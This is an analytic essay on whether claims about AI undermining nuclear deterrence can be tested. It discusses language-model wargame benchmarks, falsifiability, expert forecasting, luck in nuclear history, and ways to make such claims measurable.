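*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four from Chinese companies. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do in an invented situation, rather than playing against each other. They answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

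In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. When asked separately whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, the models almost always advised against it.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study but recommended them in under 2 per cent of its answers to the questions from Jensen and colleagues. The games had many turns, a winner and sometimes a deadline, and the questions had none of these, so a rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret without knowing the rules behind it.

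The answers were also inconsistent. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, their answers included both a nuclear threat or strike and something milder. An official who asked only once might get a recommendation that the same model would change if asked again.

Changing the country had a bigger effect than changing the wording. The models chose nuclear threats or strikes 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies. For example, a quarter of the sampled answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the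 same questions, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

Leo Keay used more realistic scenarios, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave a model material on military doctrine, past crises and earlier wargames, then ran the scenarios hundreds of times. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay reports that nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Their use usually stayed limited, and clear victories were rare. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but the model had been given findings from wargames, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

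### Players who are not presidents

Human players also know that nobody will die, and few have made a comparable decision. Good games can partly overcome these limits. Thomas Schelling recalled that players in the games of the 1960s began to treat the crisis as real, or as one that could be. In an online version of the hacking game, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same scenario in a survey. The players were clearly paying attention, but they might not make the same choices with real cities at risk.

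Players also bring their own assumptions. In the hacking game, 59 per cent of players had a real country in mind, though not all had the same one. American players struggled to see why a state would fight over the border region unless it contained something valuable, and they gave great weight to a port that appeared only in the briefing booklet.

The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Real danger might make leaders more careful than players, in which case the 9 per cent rate of nuclear use is too high. But real leaders might also be exhausted, badly informed or afraid of losing power, and players in a three-hour exercise face little of that. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the overall rate, because all the teams played under the same conditions.

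Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group, or some 2,000 players altogether, to distinguish reliably between a 21 per cent rate of nuclear use and an 11 per cent rate. The hacking game had fewer than 30 teams per group on average. The game provides fairly good evidence that an exploit makes nuclear use more likely, but weak evidence that an exploit is more dangerous when its owner has no flaw.

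The hacking game also tested only one level of confidence, because every exploit had the same "high probability of success". Tan's formula implies that small differences in confidence should matter a great deal to a state considering a first strike. Researchers could tell different teams that an exploit had a 50, 90 or 99 per cent chance of working and see at which level teams became willing to attack. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments and other funders to pay for more experimental wargames now, while the results can still influence policy.

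## Why the claims escape both proof and refutation

Researchers could repeat the hacking game with more players to see whether its results replicate, but they cannot test the two claims behind the debate this way. Pessimists about deterrence say that some future AI could disarm a rival, and that if one AI fails, a more capable one may succeed. Optimists say that deterrence will hold, and that if a new capability threatens it, a countermeasure may follow.

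The same difficulty arises in individual cases. SDI's supporters answered the physicists' list of shortfalls by pointing to rapid progress. Stefanick's search calculation covers only known sensors, so a pessimist can reply that a superintelligence would invent others. An optimist can answer almost any new sensor by proposing a decoy, and a better decoy if the first fails.

Pessimists could prove their claim only if a disarming strike succeeded, and no state can rehearse one. Optimists can point to decades without a nuclear war, but those don't show that the next decade will be peaceful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that nobody yet has the evidence to assess the claims empirically, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. It also describes the "AI effect", the habit of using "AI" for whatever computers can't do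 yet. Once a program could beat people at draughts or Go, people called it ordinary software. "Some future AI" therefore tends to mean a system better than the one that has just failed.

### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would refute it. "The US Navy will find all of Russia's missile submarines by 2035" is falsifiable, at least for someone with access to the navy's records. "Some future AI could find them" is unfalsifiable because it has no date.

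By contrast, the optimists' claim that deterrence will always hold is technically falsifiable, because a single successful disarming strike would refute it. But that refutation would come too late to be useful. Until then, an optimist can say that a countermeasure may follow, also without giving a date.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true, as a vague prediction of atomic power would have been in 1933. Not everyone accepts Popper's test of what counts as science. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security. The practical problem with unfalsifiable claims is that nobody finds out when they are wrong.

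### Why nobody can observe that a system is safe

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a break-in shows a computer system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. Anyone can therefore call any system insecure without risk of contradiction, unless they say when it will fail. Herley had used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

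The same reasoning applies to advice. To refute "you need this precaution to be secure", someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that any system is secure. People therefore add precautions as new attacks appear, but never get evidence that would justify dropping one. Weaker advice, such as "this precaution improves security", is nearly as hard to refute, because a precaution makes a difference only if the attack it guards against happens, just as lifeboats help only if the ship sinks.

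A peaceful decade doesn't show that a nuclear state's decoys were unnecessary, just as a safe voyage doesn't show that a ship's lifeboats were. The list of precautions can also become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that someone with a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. A submarine crew faces a milder version of the problem, because it should communicate less to keep its signals from being intercepted, but more often to make sure nobody can cut it off unnoticed.

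The comparison with computers is limited because attackers try to guess passwords every day, while nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear power. Fifteen years without a break-in are at least weak evidence that a password is good enough, but years without a strike are even weaker evidence that a state's nuclear forces would survive one. A state can, however, test many parts of its arsenal separately, for example by measuring how much noise a submarine makes.

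Herley also separates assumptions about what an attacker can't do from assumptions about what an attacker can do. A successful attack reveals a mistake about a limit, but no observation ever reveals that an analyst has credited attackers with an ability they lack. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an assumption about a limit, and AI refuted it for everyone to see. Tan's assumption that the winner of an AGI race could dominate the loser completely is about an ability, and no number of failures would refute it. Optimists mostly make claims about limits, so they run a greater risk of visible error than pessimists do, which is to their credit but doesn't make them right.

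### Experts whom no outcome could correct

In 1984, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock was looking for a research project, experts were arguing bitterly about where the Soviet Union was heading. Liberals feared that President Reagan was driving Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism and the world towards nuclear war. Conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, though the United States could contain it. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Afterwards, as Tetlock recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, nearly everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been crumbling anyway.

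A summary of a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people conclude what they already believed, whatever happens. Both explanations of Gorbachev also depend on what the Soviet Union would have done if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which nobody can check. Historians who disagree about whether SDI helped to end the Cold War have the same problem.

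The argument about AI could escape proof and refutation in the same way. If nobody has disarmed a nuclear power by 2045, optimists will say that it was never possible, and pessimists will say that their warnings worked or that AI needs another decade. If a navy instead learns in 2035 to follow all of a rival's submarines, pessimists will feel vindicated, while optimists will say that the rival is about to adapt and that nobody has dared to attack.

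Vague language makes the claims harder to prove or refute. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) noted, when discussing newspaper columnists, that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about a 10 to an 85 per cent chance. "Can" appears in the title of Pimpale's article, "could" in the title of RAND's AGI scenarios, and "might" in the title of RAND's workshop report, although Pimpale at least gives dates and prices.

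Numerical forecasts can still be overconfident. In Tetlock's early studies, events that experts gave an 85 per cent chance happened about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Tetlock concludes that experts know less about the future than they think, not that they are useless. Overconfidence is more dangerous in a leader with nuclear weapons. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists it among four biases that affect such leaders' decisions, and warns that institutions and public opinion constrain many leaders of new nuclear powers less than they constrain democratic leaders.

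### Luck and the years without nuclear war

Optimists rely heavily on the historical record, but Benoît Pelopidas, a nuclear weapons scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks they read too much into it. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) argues that scholars have failed to account for luck's role in preventing nuclear war, though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), examines three failures to learn from past crises and argues that overconfidence in people's control over nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

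In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Nuclear war might have followed if he had trusted the report. Both optimists and pessimists can cite the episode, either as a success for human judgement or as a reason to ask what another officer would have done.

Pelopidas also describes a "survivability bias". Scholars can study only the crises that the world survived. If one had ended in all-out nuclear war, few scholars might be left to record that deterrence had failed.

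Even without that bias, the record says less than it seems to. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly, and no nuclear state has attacked another with nuclear weapons. This table shows how likely such a record would be if the yearly chance of nuclear war were constant:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
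| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes a yearly chance of 5 per cent look implausible, but such a long peace is only about twice as likely at a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Over a century, those two rates imply about a 10 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of war, respectively. The record also doesn't show how much of the peace came from deterrence, how much from luck and how much from leaders who had no wish to attack.

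Luck can become an unfalsifiable explanation too. If analysts treat both a near miss and a quiet decade as evidence that the world was lucky, nothing could count against that explanation. Historians can avoid this by examining one crisis at a time and asking whether a working procedure would still have prevented war if a particular person had acted differently.

### Secrets, and warnings that change what happens

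Pessimists can say that a navy able to follow every enemy submarine would keep quiet about it, and optimists can say that states are saving their best decoys for a war. Both are probably right about how governments behave, so the lack of public evidence should not change anyone's view much in either direction.

Secrecy often delays the test of a claim without preventing it. The public did not learn how well the US Navy had tracked Soviet submarines until long after it mattered, and historians can now use Kataev's papers to check what Moscow planned in response to SDI. Analysts could write down today what they expect the archives of the 2020s to show. Those predictions would do little for current policy, but they would make it harder for analysts to misremember their old opinions as wiser than they were.

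Warnings are also hard to test because people act on them. Suppose an analyst warns that the United States will be able to track all of China's mobile launchers by 2032. China then builds decoys and changes the launchers' routes, and most of the launchers are still safe in 2032. The forecast was wrong, but the warning may have been good advice. A warning can also help bring about what it describes if it persuades a government to pay for the tracking system or frightens the rival into preparing to fire early.

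Forecasters can deal with much of this by making the forecast conditional. The forecast "If China keeps its present routines, the United States will be able to track every launcher by 2032" is false if China changes nothing and the tracking fails. If China changes its routines, the forecast is untested. A pessimist who credits the warning with saving the launchers should be able to name what China changed because of it. Podvig made this kind of check on the Soviet projects supposedly launched in response to SDI.

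### Who has to prove what

The pessimists' strongest argument doesn't assume an all-powerful AI. They can point out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that the Soviet Union left its submarines exposed for years, and that a deterrent has to work for as long as the rivalry lasts. If each decade brought a 5 per cent chance of a serious gap in a state's defences, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 23 per cent.

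Optimists only need to show that leaders would doubt an untested system too much to risk their own cities on it, not that every gap will close. Even great superiority often brings little control. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it give way on what it cares about most.

These two cases are more compatible than their authors might expect, because a gap could open without any leader being willing to use it. Each side still tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Optimists treat the survival of deterrence as normal, so they expect anyone who predicts its end to show how it would happen. Pessimists reason like safety engineers, who expect the builder of a bridge to show that it will stand. Herley objects to unfalsifiable security advice partly because it reverses the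 usual burden by treating a precaution as useful until someone proves otherwise, which nobody can do.

It makes more sense to attach the burden of proof to decisions than to beliefs. A general who proposes a disarming strike should have to show that it will work, which is probably impossible. A minister who wants to scrap missile submarines because AI will soon find them should have to show that it will. An official who wants to check command systems for software flaws, a "no-regrets" step, needs much less evidence.

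Pessimists also argue that the stakes are so high that even a small probability justifies action. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people is an expected loss of a million lives. Lalwani similarly says that governments should take a sudden leap in AI seriously even if they consider it unlikely. This argument is persuasive for hiring experts or monitoring progress. As a general rule, it would justify too many actions, since anyone can imagine another catastrophe and, as Herley says of security advice, no budget could cover every unfalsifiable claim.

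Pointing to high stakes helps even less when the precaution is itself dangerous. Suppose a "dead hand" lowers the chance of a successful disarming strike by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of an accidental nuclear war by 0.2 points. If either would kill 100 million people, the precaution would save 100,000 lives on average and take 200,000. Because both catastrophes are the same size, the decision depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. A preventive attack on a rival's AI project poses a similar problem. Winter-Levy observes that states know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess how bad losing a race to AGI would be.

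### Two loose claims made testable

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments require an explicit probability, a well-defined outcome and a time limit. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) followed this approach in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asking 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045.

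To be testable, claims about AI and deterrence should name the force at risk, the date, the success rate, the countermeasures the defender may use, and some early signs. They should also avoid terms that nobody can score, unlike the number of weapons found, which is easier to count. Winter-Levy says that "unacceptable damage" depends on the leaders, the stakes and psychology, and that "decisive strategic advantage" conflates several different things.

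Here is one loose claim from each side, rewritten with invented numbers:

| | Pessimist: "AI will make the oceans transparent" | Optimist: "States will always be able to hide mobile missiles" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Four American missile submarines on patrol, hunted by other American forces | 50 trucks built to resemble missile launchers, hunted by satellites and drones across a large region |
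| Date | By the end of 2035 | Until the end of 2035 |
| Success rate | The hunters locate all four at the same moment, to within 10 kilometres, in 60 trials out of 60 | At least five trucks stay hidden in 60 trials out of 60 |
| Countermeasures | Anything in service, and the crews don't know when a trial will begin | Netting, decoys and changes of route, with two years to respond to each new tracking system |
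| Early sign | By 2030, the hunters find at least two of the four in half the trials | By 2030, the drivers have recovered from at least one new tracking system within two years |

Evidence could now show either claim to be false. If the hunters don't succeed by 2035, a pessimist can change the date to 2045, but should say openly that the earlier forecast was wrong.

The trials would not settle whether a disarming strike is possible, because they would test only the ability to find targets, not to destroy them, and the hiders might hold back their best tricks. Near-certainty would also require many trials. Sixty successes in a row would justify 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is above 95 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 99 per cent would take about 300 successes without a failure. These figures would apply to a real strike only if the trials resembled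 a war.

Secrecy would be a problem for the submarine trials, since no navy wants to announce that its submarines are easy to find, but officials could still use the results privately. Civilian researchers could run a simpler version of the truck trials with commercial satellites and publish everything.

### Evidence that changes a belief part of the way

Evidence can be useful long before it proves or refutes a claim. Suppose someone gives the rewritten submarine claim a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and the early sign appears in 2030. They had given the sign a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Because the sign is three times likelier if the claim is true, Bayes' rule triples the odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25 per cent chance.

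If the sign doesn't appear, the chance should fall to about 5 per cent. Anyone who would become more confident on seeing the sign has to become less confident if it doesn't appear. Pessimists break this rule when they take every new sensor as confirmation but dismiss every failed one, as do optimists who learn only from successful countermeasures.

The same sign would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. Reasonable people can therefore look at the same evidence and still disagree, although enough good evidence should bring their estimates together. A second, independent sign of equal strength would raise the 25 per cent estimate to 50 per cent.

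Independence matters for expert opinion as well. Tetlock imagines President Obama's advisers all giving a 75 per cent chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound. If they had all seen the same information, the answer would still be 75 per cent. If they had each relied on different evidence, such as satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from spies, the chance would be higher. The optimists' studies overlap a good deal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani draw on Stefanick, MacDonald and Geist, so their agreement with those authors is not a separate confirmation.

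### The nine cases compared

Some of the nine cases are much easier to correct than others. Pimpale makes predictions about prices that anyone can look up, while a scenario offered only as a possibility can hardly be wrong.

| Case | Method | Link of the claim | Kind of evidence | What would count against its main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Technical and political debate about a real programme | Possibility, adaptation | Laboratory measurements, cost estimates, Soviet papers | A shield that stops a large attack with unfamiliar decoys and costs less than the missiles needed to beat it |
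| RAND's 2017 workshops | Expert discussion | Possibility, trust | Informed opinion | States learn of a rival's apparently effective tracking system and change nothing |
| Part-by-part audit | Separate study of each type of force | Possibility, adaptation | Physics, search calculations, known countermeasures | A navy repeatedly finds all its own missile submarines in surprise trials |
| Geist's argument | Theoretical limits on computers | Possibility | Mathematical results and the logic of false data | Software that reliably sees through new deceptions by people who know how it works |
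| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Strategic argument and game theory | Adaptation | Models and historical comparisons | A state openly nears superintelligence and its rivals make no attempt to stop it |
| Pimpale's argument | Cost model | Adaptation | Company accounts, prices, engineering estimates | AI does most engineering at rocket companies, but prices fall only threefold |
| Claude Mythos | Tests of current AI | Timing | Performance on commercial software and cryptography | Progress in hacking stalls, or better models still fail against realistic copies of isolated networks |
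| RAND's AGI scenarios | Invented futures | Political control | Interviews and stated assumptions | Little for a scenario offered as merely possible, though events can contradict its assumptions |
| Wargames | Invented crises with people or language models | Trust | Players' choices, some from randomised groups | In larger games, teams with an exploit use nuclear weapons no more often than teams without one |
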